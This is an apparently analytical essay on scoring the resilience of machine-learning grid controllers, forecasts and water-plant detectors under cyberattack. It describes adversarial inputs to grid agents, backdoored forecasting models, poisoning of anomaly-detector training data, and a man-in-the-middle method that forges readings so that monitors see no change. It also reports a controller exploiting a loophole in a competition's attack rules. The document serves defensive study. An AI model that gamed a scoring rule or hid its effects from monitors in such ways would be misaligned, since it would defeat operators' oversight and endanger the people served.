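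Counting performance as zero until the end of the run may seem too harsh, because in the example it means a blackout of 6,000 steps, or nearly three weeks, whereas real operators would start restoring power at once. If they needed two days, or 576 steps, and performance then returned to normal, the total loss from the attack would be 676 units. The loss from the random faults was 1,120, so they would again look worse. The attack would have to keep the grid down for more than 1,020 steps, about three and a half days, to rank as more harmful.

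This odd result comes from treating the agent's reward as service. The controls that Krame Kadurha and colleagues list for their grid are rerouting power, adjusting power stations, curtailing renewables and using storage, none of which cuts off customers. A grid that survives random faults in such a simulator has therefore presumably supplied everyone, even if the agent's reward fell by half because lines were heavily loaded or power stations ran inefficiently. If testers measured electricity supplied instead, the random faults would show no loss and the two-day blackout would show a loss of 576 steps of full service. For a fair comparison, testers should both measure service and keep counting after the collapse.

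A simulator also tends to exaggerate a collapse because it ends the run for the whole grid at once, whereas some regions of a real grid might keep power. Testers who know which regions would keep power can count them as partial service. Otherwise, they can assume a total blackout, state the restoration time they assume, and check whether a shorter or longer time changes the ranking.

Competition organisers already penalise grid collapse. In the 2026 challenge, the operating cost includes a blackout cost if the run ends early, even if the agent performed well for most of the week. The operation score is −100 for an immediate failure and 0 for a controller that does nothing. It makes up 80% of the total score, and the use of renewable energy makes up the rest. But the score combines blackouts with the cost of ordinary operation, so readers can't tell from it how much service customers lost.

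The ISO/IEC standard offers a check that doesn't use averages. A reachability property states whether an agent can end up in a given set of states in a given environment. Testers could define those states as a collapsed grid and examine whether any false data within the attack budget could lead to them. A collapse would count as a failure whether it happened on day two or day 20. The check covers the whole control loop, not just the neural network's output, but it requires a mathematical model of the grid and doesn't show how long restoration would take.

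### How far the result carries

Tjhay and colleagues tested one agent on a small grid, so the size of the drop may be specific to that agent. Newer agents survive longer when they aren't attacked, but this doesn't show how they would respond to an attack. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) reports average peak survival of about 7,400 to 7,500 of the 8,064 steps for two of them. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments on a 14-bus grid, found that agents still struggle in adversarial settings.

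The attacks changed only the agent's inputs. Poisoned training data, a backdoor, or an attack that combined false data with real line outages might produce a different pattern. The experiments also can't show whether an operator would have stepped in during the decline, which matters when a recovery lasts several days.

As with a doctored forecast, testers should also compare the attacked agent with no agent at all, because switching the agent off can be a poor fallback. In local tests on the larger competition grid, Krame Kadurha and colleagues found that a do-nothing controller completed only 152 of 764 week-long scenarios.

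Tjhay and colleagues define the measures over episodes but apply them to steps, so researchers who follow the definitions literally may get different figures. This makes the exact values, such as 109 against 146, less reliable than the large gap in survival. The early-collapse problem doesn't depend on those values, because it affects any average that ends when the system fails.

### Training agents against attackers

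Adversarial training trains a model on manipulated inputs so that it performs better when it meets them later. Three 2026 studies of energy systems show that this can greatly reduce the damage from attacks, but none reports recovery time as a score.

In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained an agent to keep voltages within 5% of normal on a simulated 123-bus distribution network with 20 solar installations. Each hour the agent adjusts solar inverters, batteries and other equipment. The attacker has full knowledge of the agent and can shift each voltage reading by up to 10% of the normal voltage. The attacker either calculates the change in one step or, in a stronger attack, refines it over 20 steps.

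| Ordinary agent, 50 simulated days | No attack | One-step attack | Refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per day (higher is better) | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| Voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |

This is a second case in which a score ranks attacks in the wrong order. The one-step attack lowers the reward more, but the refined attack causes nearly twice as many violations. This may be because the reward also penalizes power losses and equipment use, so an attack that triggers a lot of needless switching can lower the reward more than one that leaves customers with unsafe voltages. Early collapse cannot explain the difference, because every run lasts 24 hours.

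After training against the refined attack, the agent had no voltage violations under either attack. An agent trained against only the one-step attack had none under that attack but 257 under the refined one. The trained agents also earned slightly more reward than the ordinary agent when nobody attacked. However, the attack budget limits the size of each change but doesn't require the false voltages to agree with one another or with the power flows, so an operator's bad-data check might catch some of these attacks. Chung and Zhang count violations, rewards and equipment switches, which don't show how quickly voltages return to normal after an attack stops.

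Training can also have side effects. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated farm of two wind turbines. The front turbine slows the wind for the one behind it, so a controller can raise the total output by turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind. An attacker could falsify wind-speed readings by up to 4 metres per second, when the true speed was only 6 to 7.

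The study's most successful method trained each new controller against the latest attacker and each new attacker against the latest controller. Compared with turbines that simply face the wind, the worst case improved from a 39% loss of power to a 7.9% gain. Power output is close to the service that a wind farm delivers, so this result is more informative than a change in an abstract reward. But some controllers in the sequence lost the ability to operate with ordinary sensor noise or with no false data at all, which would harm a wind farm's performance on every normal day.

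Quick and colleagues also tested a conventional controller whose design limits how far false readings can mislead it. At worst, it could do no better than turbines that face the wind. Under attack it often lost its advantage over them, but it never suffered the large losses of the weaker trained controllers. Limiting what a controller can do may therefore protect it with less effort than training it against every attacker. The tests lasted just over half an hour and included no attack-free period afterwards, so they could not measure recovery.

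*Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems* (Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui, 2026) comes closest to measuring recovery. It studies agents that keep a grid's frequency steady by adjusting power stations in three regions. In one test, the agent in one region received false readings until the 60-second mark. The disturbance spread to the other two regions, and its effects lasted several seconds after the readings were correct again. The agent's inputs include a running total of past errors, so the false readings continued to influence its decisions after the 60-second mark.

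This is one way an ML controller can delay recovery, and a test that ends with the attack would miss it. After retraining, the agents kept frequency deviations small even when all three regions received false data at once. Dini and colleagues show this in graphs of frequency over time but don't calculate a recovery time. They had trained these agents against calculated attacks but tested them with random false data, so the graphs don't show how well the agents would withstand a skilled attacker.

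Earlier work on Grid2Op used a different kind of opponent that cuts power lines. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) found that agents trained with an opponent earned lower rewards during training but varied less from run to run. The smaller variation may indicate robustness, but it could also mean that the agents performed consistently worse. In the common version of this setting, the simulator automatically reconnects the line after the attack, so part of the recovery happens whatever the agent does.

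### Checking each action before it happens

A run-time safety shield is a separate program that checks an agent's proposed action before it is carried out. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) built one for Grid2Op. The shield simulates the next step and rejects the action if any line would be overloaded. Malik tested it on the 14-bus grid after forcing a line outage.

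| Controller | Average steps survived (maximum 200) | Average peak line loading | Average rejected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Agent with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level agent with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

In the two-level version, the agent chooses a general goal and a lower level decides whether it is safe to carry out. This version needed the shield only about once in four runs, so most of the extra improvement seems to come from better proposals. On a larger grid, even the agent alone survived all 200 steps, so the shield could not improve survival.

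The 200-step limit covers less than 17 hours, compared with 28 days in the study by Tjhay and colleagues, so a controller that would fail on the second day gets a perfect result. Malik describes the outage test as measuring recovery, but the table reports survival, line loading and rejected actions, not how long the grid took to return to normal. Malik's paper also contains leftover drafting notes, which is a reason to wait for a replication before relying on its exact figures.

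Malik didn't falsify any inputs. This omission matters for attacks on ML components because a shield needs to know the true state of the grid. In Xia's *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a physics-based check that received the same falsified data as the agent it supervised approved 95% of unsafe requests.

The controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered in the competition goes further than a shield because it has no learned decision rule. It simulates many possible actions over the next ten minutes and chooses among them. It completed 189 of 208 scenarios in the final test. Some of its success came from a loophole in the rules. The simulated attacker cancels an attack in a region if one of its possible targets there is already disconnected. The controller exploited this by keeping certain lines switched off, which reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 in the 764 local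 tests and raised the number of completed scenarios from 679 to 706. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison measures exposure to attacks, not the ability to withstand them. A real attacker could choose a different line and exploit the loss of spare capacity caused by keeping lines switched off.

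## From a wrong forecast to a lost service

A grid-control agent's mistakes affect the power lines within minutes, but a wrong demand forecast has to pass through a schedule, a reserve and usually a few people before customers notice it. The second of the four assumptions is that the size of the forecast error predicts how much service customers lose. If that were true, engineers could test the model by itself and estimate the lost service from its error. The studies that follow an attack from the forecast to the grid mostly contradict this assumption.

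### From weather data to delivered power

The day before delivery, a forecasting model uses temperatures from a weather service, recent demand and the calendar to estimate demand for each hour. Large power stations can take hours to start, so the operator uses this estimate to decide which of them will run. This is called unit commitment. On the day itself, software adjusts the output of the running stations to match actual demand, which is called economic dispatch. If the running stations and the reserves together can't meet demand, the operator cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid. This step, called load shedding, is the first at which a forecast that was too low leaves customers without electricity.

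Reserves absorb most errors before that point, and operators size them from experience. ERCOT (2025), which runs most of the Texas grid, drafted rules for 2026 that set the basic amount of one upward reserve from forecast errors in the same month of the previous two years. The reserve must cover the 95th percentile of cases where net load (demand minus wind and solar output) exceeded the forecast. For two slower reserves, ERCOT planned a model that combines forecast errors from 30 minutes and six hours ahead with power station breakdowns. These errors were presumably accidental, and an attacker who pushes the forecast down can cause errors of a kind that the record doesn't contain.

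The size of the reserve can also be wrong. In July 2026, ERCOT disclosed in a notice to market participants, *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026), that the model for the two slower reserves had underestimated uncertainty, partly because of mistakes in processing the forecast-error data, and that ERCOT had bought less reserve than its approved method appeared to require. An attacker who altered the same data could reduce the reserve without changing the demand forecast.

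### Why an average error predicts so little

Forecasters usually summarise accuracy as an average error, often as a percentage of demand. Suppose demand on a grid is 10,000 megawatts every hour of the day, and customers lose power only when the forecast is too low by more than the reserve.

| | Day A | Day B | Day C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | 400 MW too low all day | 900 MW too low for two hours, otherwise correct | 400 MW too low all day |
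| Average error | 400 MW (4%) | 75 MW (0.75%) | 400 MW (4%) |
| Reserve | 500 MW | 500 MW | 300 MW |
| Electricity not supplied | 0 MWh | 800 MWh | 2,400 MWh |
| Resilience score over 24 hours | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.990 |

The average error on day B is less than a fifth of that on day A, yet day B has an outage and day A does not. Days A and C have identical errors but different outcomes, because a power station is out for maintenance on day C. To work out the last two rows of the table, a reader would need the error in each hour, its direction and the reserve at that moment, not just the average error.

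*Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) makes a related argument about ordinary forecasts. Average percentage error treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike, although only those that are too low can force an operator to buy emergency power or start rolling blackouts. The paper proposes reporting how much extra capacity would cover 99.5% of a model's under-forecasts. A model could improve that figure by always forecasting too high, so the paper considers it alongside measures of bias. This is a better measure for operators, but it still describes past errors, and an attacker would try to cause the larger under-forecasts that the extra capacity doesn't cover.

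Another approach starts from the grid. *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbation that Renders DC-OPF Infeasible* (2025) looks for the smallest change in demand that leaves a simplified grid model with no workable way to run its power stations. That change is 500 megawatts on day A and 300 on day C, whichever model made the forecast.

### A real storm with large forecast errors

Winter Storm Elliott, in December 2022, was close to a natural experiment. PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, forecast its peak demand about 10% too low, but its officials told Utility Dive that they had scheduled what they believed was surplus generation. The consultancy ScottMadden's *Winter Storm Elliott* puts PJM's error at 8,000 megawatts and the error at Duke Energy Carolinas at around 10% too.

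Duke had to cut off power to some customers but PJM did not, according to *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which sets grid reliability standards. All the companies that cut off customers, including Duke, shed a little over 5,400 megawatts between them, less than PJM's forecast error.

The comparison is imperfect because forecast errors explain only part of the load shedding. At the worst moment, power stations with a combined capacity of 90,500 megawatts had failed unexpectedly across the region, and every affected company had failures of its own. Like the maintenance on day C, these failures used up the reserve that would otherwise have covered the forecast errors.

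### The 2019 attack on demand forecasts

In an early study, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) followed an attack all the way from a wrong forecast to a lost service. They trained three neural networks to forecast Swiss electricity demand, which was mostly between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts in their data. Their attacker could change only the temperatures from an online weather service and didn't know the networks' parameters.

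By changing temperatures by at most 4°F (2.2°C), the attacker cut some forecasts by more than 1,000 megawatts. The networks' average error rose from about 1.6% to between 9% and 13%. Chen, Tan and Zhang then used the false forecasts to schedule seven simulated power stations, and dispatched them against the real demand for ten weeks. They tested one attacker who trained a substitute model on past data and another who queried the real model.

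| | Attacker with a substitute model | Attacker who queries the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error, across the three networks | 9.0% to 12.7% | 11.7% to 13.1% |
| Days with load shedding | 27% | 31% |
| Days when demand changed faster than the running stations could follow | 90% | 86% |

The seven stations had a total capacity of 11,900 megawatts, more than enough for the highest demand, but customers lost power because some stations weren't running. In one example, the simulated operator left a 1,500-megawatt station off because of the false forecast, and around midday demand was over 1,000 megawatts higher than forecast. When the attacker raised the forecasts instead, the main effect was higher costs.

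A large error did cause a large loss here, as the second assumption requires. But the simulated operator held a reserve of only 3% of forecast demand, or roughly 200 to 285 megawatts, so the errors were several times the reserve. With errors that far above the reserve, almost any grid would shed load on some days. The simulated operator also couldn't start more stations after setting the day-ahead schedule, and the simulation left out the limits of the power lines. Chen, Tan and Zhang count the days with load shedding but don't report how much electricity customers lost, so nobody can calculate a resilience score from the published results.

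### Smaller errors that do more damage

Two studies from 2026 compared attacks on forecasts and found that the attack with the smaller error did more damage.

*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) studies factories that shift production to the hours when electricity is cheap, using a neural network to forecast the next day's prices on the German market. One attack was designed to make the forecast as wrong as possible. The other was designed to invert the day's price profile, so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first attack caused forecast errors two to three times as large as the second, but the second cost the factories more money.

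A factory's schedule depends mostly on which hours are cheapest and hardly at all on the general level of prices. Suppose electricity costs €60 per megawatt-hour at night and €80 in the evening. If the forecast is €110 for the night and €130 for the evening, it is wrong by €50 in both hours, but the factory still runs at night. If the forecast is €75 and €65, it is wrong by only €15, but the factory runs in the evening and pays €20 more per megawatt-hour.

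Kortmann and Cramer's answer to the question in their title is fairly reassuring. They judged that a person would start to notice the tampering when the changes exceeded about a tenth of an input's standard deviation. Below that limit, all the processes they modelled kept about 90% or more of the savings from flexible production, even though the attacker knew the price model completely. For an aluminium plant that saved €305,000 in a month, the strongest attack below the limit cost €16,800. An attack five times as strong cost €401,500, more than the plant had saved, but the false inputs would have been easy to spot. More flexible factories lost more money but about the same share of their savings. The attacks also did less harm in summer, when solar power gives daily prices a shape that is hard to invert.

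All of these losses are in euros. The model requires the factory to make its full daily output whatever the forecast, so its customers can't lose anything and a score based on output would stay at 1. Kortmann and Cramer also treat each factory separately, so they don't simulate what would happen if many factories used the same false forecast. Those factories might all move their consumption into the hours when supply is tightest, and the grid could lose some of its reserve.

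The other study concerns backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker can use to make a poisoned model err. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on forecasts of solar power and other local energy resources in four test networks. It compared an earlier backdoor, designed only to produce a chosen false forecast, with a new one designed to harm the network's operation. The new backdoor shifted the forecast less but caused a larger operating loss. The table gives the average distance from the best possible operation, as a percentage of the best possible value.

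| Task | No attack | Earlier backdoor | New backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 46.2% | 87.3% |
| Scheduling at lowest cost | 1.3% | 13.3% | 18.5% |
| Both together, with electric-car charging | 3.1% | 17.2% | 27.8% |

Per unit of forecast deviation, the new backdoor did about twice as much damage in voltage control, 1.3 times as much in scheduling and 1.7 times as much in the combined task. On clean inputs, the poisoned models forecast almost as well as the normal ones.

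In voltage control, the percentages combine wasted power with a penalty for bad voltages, and in scheduling they are costs. Like the factories' losses, they don't measure lost service. The rate at which voltages left the permitted range is closer to what customers experience. Under the new backdoor, this rate averaged 0.8% in voltage control, compared with 0.1% without an attack, and it was lower in the other two tasks.

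In one case from the paper, the same forecast error leads to either an operating loss or an outage, depending on whether the operator can throttle electric car chargers. The false forecast overstates solar power, so the operator doesn't charge the batteries enough before the evening, when many drivers want to charge quickly. If the operator can throttle the chargers, drivers wait longer and the operator pays more for electricity. If it can't, the optimisation program finds no way to run the network within its limits.

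Even without an attack, a more accurate forecast is not always more useful. In *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026), a 12% improvement in a standard forecast score changed the average operating cost by less than 0.1%. A model trained to reduce costs lowered them by 2.8%, although its forecast score was 18.5% worse than that of a model trained for accuracy.

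### When there is almost no reserve

After a blackout, operators have to reconnect customers with little spare capacity, so small errors matter more. Demand also surges. Refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners that would normally take turns all switch on together, which engineers call cold load pickup. A common way to describe it is

P(t) = P₀(1 + a·e^(−t/τ))

P₀ is normal demand, t is the time since reconnection, a is the initial size of the surge relative to P₀, and τ sets how long the surge takes to fade. For homes reconnected in the morning, one set of measurements gave a = 1.33 and τ = 11.5 minutes. A group of homes that normally draws 100 kilowatts would draw 233 at first and still draw 149 after 11.5 minutes. Commercial buildings reconnected in the morning have a smaller surge, at 62% of normal demand, but it fades more slowly, with a τ of 144 minutes.

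A network running on batteries and solar panels also has little inertia. In a conventional power station, heavy spinning machinery stores energy and slows any change in frequency when supply and demand don't match. Batteries and solar panels connect through electronic inverters and have no such machinery, so the same mismatch changes the frequency faster. Operators must therefore limit how much the supply changes from one step to the next.

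Chen, Xie and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of an attack at this stage, which used a modified 123-bus network. The researchers split the network into four small grids. Each started from one source that could set voltage and frequency by itself, then added more sources and customers in up to four stages. An optimisation program planned the stages from a demand forecast and gave priority to important customers. The attacker falsified a few weather inputs to the forecasts for seven of the 123 buses. The researchers built the restoration plan from the false forecasts, then checked whether it would work with the true demand.

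The attacker didn't need to change many input values. For a restaurant, 12 well-chosen changes to the inputs of one neural network raised the squared forecast error by 2.4, more than the 1.9 from changing one input variable for all 72 hours. With 72 well-chosen changes, the error rose by 3.9. For homes, the increases were much smaller, at most 0.9 on the same network.

The restoration plan broke down in three of the four small grids.

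| Small grid and stage | Demand in the plan | True demand | Error | Does the plan work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid 1, first stage | 631 kW | 634 kW | 3 kW (0.5%) | Yes |
| Grid 4, first stage | 648 kW | 669 kW | 21 kW (3.1%) | Yes |
| Grid 4, second stage | 2,822 kW | 2,844 kW | 22 kW (0.8%) | No |
| Grid 2, third stage | 3,004 kW | 3,013 kW | 9 kW (0.3%) | No |
| Grid 3, third stage | 1,469 kW | 1,475 kW | 6 kW (0.4%) | No |

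Grid 4 survives a 21-kilowatt error in its first stage, but a 6-kilowatt error causes grid 3 to fail in its third. In the first stage, the source that sets the frequency can supply any amount up to its maximum. From the second stage on, it may change its output only by a limited step, and most of the other sources stay at their planned output. The published figures suggest that the frequency-setting source could cover 21 of the 22 kilowatts missing in grid 4's second stage.

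A failed stage can have consequences far larger than the error that caused it. Grid 4's demand rises by nearly 2,200 kilowatts between its first and second stages. If restoration stopped between them, an error of 22 kilowatts would delay reconnecting about a hundred times as much demand. The attack would appear on a performance curve as a longer recovery, which a resilience score does register.

But the simulation is better evidence about the plan than about the attack. The researchers treated the clean forecast as the true demand, so without an attack the forecast had no error. Real forecasts are less accurate, and the networks in the 2019 study were off by about 1.6% on average with no attacker. In the simulation, errors below 1% caused three of the small grids to fail, so a plan with this little margin would presumably fail on many ordinary days. The tampering also didn't change the order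 in which customers were due to be reconnected. The researchers suggest letting the other sources carry more of the load in the early stages, so that the one that sets the frequency keeps some spare capacity for later. This would help against ordinary forecast errors as much as against attacks.

It is also unclear what customers would lose. Under the check, a stage is infeasible if no setting of the sources satisfies all the limits. The researchers warn that carrying out such a plan could cause a second blackout, but they don't simulate one. A careful operator might instead leave one street disconnected for another quarter of an hour, which would be a small loss.

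### What the simulations leave out

The attack simulations leave out some things that would make the attacks less harmful, such as people changing the forecasts. According to *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026), California's grid operators may adjust demand forecasts to have more fast-changing capacity available. An operator who adds a margin on a hot day could cancel out the effect of a doctored weather feed without suspecting it. The simulations pass the false forecast straight to the scheduling program, and none measures how often a person would step in.

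Other omissions make the simulations too optimistic. The 2019 study assumes that every scheduled power station runs as planned, but during Winter Storm Elliott, power stations broke down as demand surged. The restoration simulation assumes that each source starts on schedule. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, some of the power stations meant to start without outside electricity failed, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, a report on the official investigation. The operators restored supply anyway, so they must have had alternatives that a fixed plan doesn't include.

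## Attacks that falsify the performance record

In a simulation, researchers can read the true state of the system from the computer's memory. In *An AI-Enabled Hybrid Cyber-Physical Framework for Adaptive Control in Smart Grids* (2025), for example, the simulation itself calculates a resilience index from how far the grid strays from normal behaviour. The operator of a real plant has only the reported readings. If an attacker falsifies them, the reading from sensor i at time t becomes

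ỹ_i(t) = y_i(t) + a_i(t)

Here y_i is the true value and a_i is what the attacker adds. A score calculated from ỹ can be wrong whenever a_i isn't zero. The third assumption is that the performance record is truthful and shows when trouble began. This assumption therefore holds almost automatically in a simulation but may fail in the plant.

### Who can change the numbers

In a water plant, the record usually starts at a flow meter or a pressure sensor. A controller reads the sensor, and supervisory software (SCADA) collects the readings and displays them to the operators. A database called a historian stores them, and an analyst later exports them to calculate the score. Anyone who changes the data at one of these points also changes what later points receive. *zkSTAR* (2025), a proposed system for tamper-resistant attack detection, considers attackers who compromise the sensors and those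 who manipulate SCADA to suppress alarms.

Attackers have already manipulated data on operators' displays in several sectors and caused disruption and financial loss, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory the FBI wrote with other US agencies.

An attack can leave the service and the record in three different conditions.

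| | Service | Record | Example in a water plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible outage | Falls | Falls | A pump stops and the pressure drops |
| Hidden loss of safety margin | Normal for now | Normal | Someone disables the standby pump while the main pump runs |
| False record of normal operation | Falls or becomes unsafe | Normal | The tank runs dry while the screens show it full |

A resilience score works best when an outage is obvious. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes such a case, in which an attack led some US utilities to issue boil-water notices and switch to manual operation.

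### When the service looks fine

The attack on Polish energy equipment in December 2025 shows that a system can lose its safety margin without losing service. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes how attackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms. The grid operator could no longer communicate with the sites or control them remotely, but they kept producing electricity. A performance curve of their output would have stayed flat, even though the operator could not have reduced that output remotely in an emergency.

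Published accounts can also disagree about whether any service was lost. Zografopoulos and colleagues link cyberattacks in Poland in 2025 to a grid outage affecting about half a million people. CERT Polska appears to describe the same attacks but reports no such outage. It says that one target was a plant supplying heat to almost half a million customers, and that the heat stayed on.

Batteries can lose their margin in the same way. If a battery reports 80 megawatt-hours but holds only 40, nobody loses power until the operator tries to use the missing half. Zografopoulos and colleagues propose checking for this with a "decision integrity gap":

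DIG = Σ(reported energy − true energy) / Σ(maximum energy)

They point out that the usual measures, such as unserved energy and recovery time, don't show whether operators had trustworthy information. But if an attacker overstates the energy in one battery by 40 megawatt-hours and understates it in another by the same amount, the errors cancel and the gap is zero. Adding up the absolute errors would fix that, but the operator would still need to know the true energy, which the falsified readings don't provide.

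Even accurate sensors can fail to reveal a fault if the controller compensates well. When a pipe leaks, a controller may run the pump harder and keep the pressure normal, so the leak shows up only in the pump's power use. Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Detection-Control Games under Hidden Modes*, call this "resilience-induced blindness". They simulated a system that switches between a normal and a compromised mode, with a detector that infers the current mode. While the mode stayed the same, controllers that corrected deviations more forcefully generally performed better. When the mode switched, several gentler controllers did better than the most forceful one, because strong corrections removed the differences that the detector needed to distinguish the modes. A more sensitive detector shortened the detection delay and partly reduced the effect. The model is small and linear, and the reversal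 did not occur in every run, but it suggests that engineers should record how hard a controller is working as well as the service it maintains.

### Thirty missing hours

Detection time, recovery time and lost area depend on when the disturbance started. Zografopoulos and colleagues, for instance, add up lost performance from that moment and compare it with the performance level just before it. If the fault began earlier than recorded, the total leaves out the early loss, and the comparison level may be too low.

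Suppose an attacker partly closes a valve in a water network at hour 0. Customers get 90 units of water an hour instead of 100, but the attacker forges the flow readings so they stay at 100. The operator notices at hour 30, after customers complain, and restores full service at hour 34. The incident log starts when the operator notices and records the true flow from then on.

| | What happened | What the log shows |
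|---|---|---|
| Start of the disturbance | Hour 0 | Hour 30 |
| Time until detection | 30 hours | 0 hours |
| Recovery time | 34 hours | 4 hours |
| Water not supplied | 340 units | 40 units |
| Score over 48 hours | 0.929 | 0.992 |
| Score from start to recovery | 0.900 | 0.900 |

The last row is the same in both columns because service was 10% low throughout. An average taken only over the disturbance therefore hides the missing 30 hours. Software that automatically marks the stages of a disturbance would also miss those hours, because it reads the same record.

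The log would also show no benefit from better detection. If the utility bought a monitor that detected the fault at hour 2, and the repair still took four hours, customers would lose 60 units instead of 340. The log would show a four-hour recovery and a loss of 40 units with or without the monitor. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) describes a measure that would show the improvement, because it compares how long an attack is visible to the detector with how long it affects performance.

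If the attacker had left the flow readings alone, the historian would contain the whole dip, and an analyst could correct the starting time later. With forged readings, the analyst can make that correction only if someone else measured the flow.

In April 2025, hackers opened a flood gate at a Norwegian dam and released 500 litres of water a second for four hours before anyone detected the attack, according to Reuters' *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (2025). A log that began at detection would have omitted almost all of the 7.2 million litres released. The consequences were limited because the dam served a fishery and was not part of the power grid, The Record reports.

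Sometimes an attack has several possible starting times, even when investigators have good evidence. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* covers a smaller Polish plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The intruder began exploring the plant's network on 18 December, was active on the 29th from about 5:30, and began what CERT Polska counts as the attack itself at about 7:00. The attack stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff began recovery work at about 7:30 and at first blamed the shutdown on a contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance at the time. Customers still had heat and electricity throughout, so a score based on their supply would have been perfect whichever starting time an analyst chose.

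### How a detector learns what is normal

Anomaly detectors are supposed to shorten the hidden period. They usually learn from records of ordinary operation, because plants have plenty of those and few records of attacks. The detectors learn which readings tend to occur together, such as a running pump and a rising tank level. They give each new set of readings an anomaly score and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Some detectors measure the distance to the most similar past readings. Others compress the readings into a few main patterns and check how well they can reconstruct the original readings from those patterns.

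Readings taken during attacks overlap with normal ones, so no threshold separates them perfectly. *Beyond Resilience* (2026) reports a test on HAI, an industrial control dataset that includes attacks. At the threshold it used, 5% of normal readings and 79.4% of readings taken during attacks would trigger an alarm. A plant that checked its readings every second would get about 180 false alarms an hour, so its engineers would probably raise the threshold and miss more of the attack readings.

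Earlier research mostly concerned attacks on detectors already in service. In 2020, Erba and colleagues studied attackers constrained by the plant's physics, and Zizzo and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls only some of the readings can still mislead a detector.

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when training records are wrong, a form of poisoning that can also happen by accident. They used one dataset, from the SWaT water treatment testbed, with about 450,000 sets of readings, 12% of them from attacks. They trained 11 detectors on normal readings mixed with attack readings labelled as normal, adding attack readings equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the normal data. They chose the attack readings either at random or for their similarity to average normal operation. In a third version,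 they instead added random noise to some of the normal readings.

| Detector | F1 score, clean training data | Lowest F1 score after contamination | Attack readings missed, clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (a neural network that reads sequences) | 88% | 44% | 20% |
| LOF (compares local density) | 88% | 22% | 14% |
| KNN (distance to similar readings) | 85% | 20% | 23% |
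| PCA (main patterns) | 81% | 77% | 31% |
| HBOS (a histogram for each sensor) | 77% | 76% | 34% |
| Isolation forest (random splits of the data) | 73% | 73% | 42% |

Including 1% of randomly chosen attack readings in the training data cut KNN's F1 score from 85% to 34% and LOF's from 88% to 40%. KNN scores a new reading by its distance to the fifth most similar one in the training data. An attack that lasts several minutes leaves many nearly identical readings, so having a few of them in the training data probably makes the rest score as normal. PCA and the histograms summarise all the data together, so a small share of bad records changes them less. The noise had little effect on any detector, though Ozbek and colleagues tested only one level.

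Isolation forest was the steadiest detector, with no loss of performance when the training data was contaminated, but it missed 42% of attack readings even when trained on clean data. PCA is a better compromise on this dataset, although it missed 31%.

The experiment may exaggerate the damage, because the added readings and the test readings came from the same attacks. A detector whose archive contained traces of a different attack might do better. The experiment may also understate the damage, because the researchers set each threshold with clean, correctly labelled data, which a plant with a corrupted archive might not have. They also counted individual readings and did not measure the time until the first alarm. A detector that misses 70% of an attack's readings might still raise an alarm within seconds or miss the first several hours.

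Late detection can contaminate the training data. In the water network, an operator who dates the fault from hour 30 will label the previous 30 hours as normal operation. Those hours make up 1.4% of a 90-day training set. The attacker forged the flow readings, but other sensors may have recorded the effects of the closed valve, and the next version of the detector would learn to treat those effects as normal.

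### Changing the water without changing the screen

An attacker who forges readings well enough doesn't need to corrupt a detector. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) simulates fluoride dosing with a model based on data from a plant in Malaysia. The attacker sits on the network between the controller and the plant, and changes both the commands going out and the readings coming back.

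The attacker first learns how fluoride levels respond to dosing. During the attack, the attacker adds a hidden command, predicts its effect and subtracts the prediction from the reading. If the attacker's model predicts α times the true effect, then

change on the screen = (1 − α) × true change

Suppose the target is 0.50 units and the attacker raises the true level to 0.60. With a model that predicts 95% of the effect, the screen shows 0.505 before the plant's controller reacts to the small difference. With a perfect model, the screen shows 0.500 and the monitor receives the same readings as it would without an attack, so no analysis of those readings can reveal the attack.

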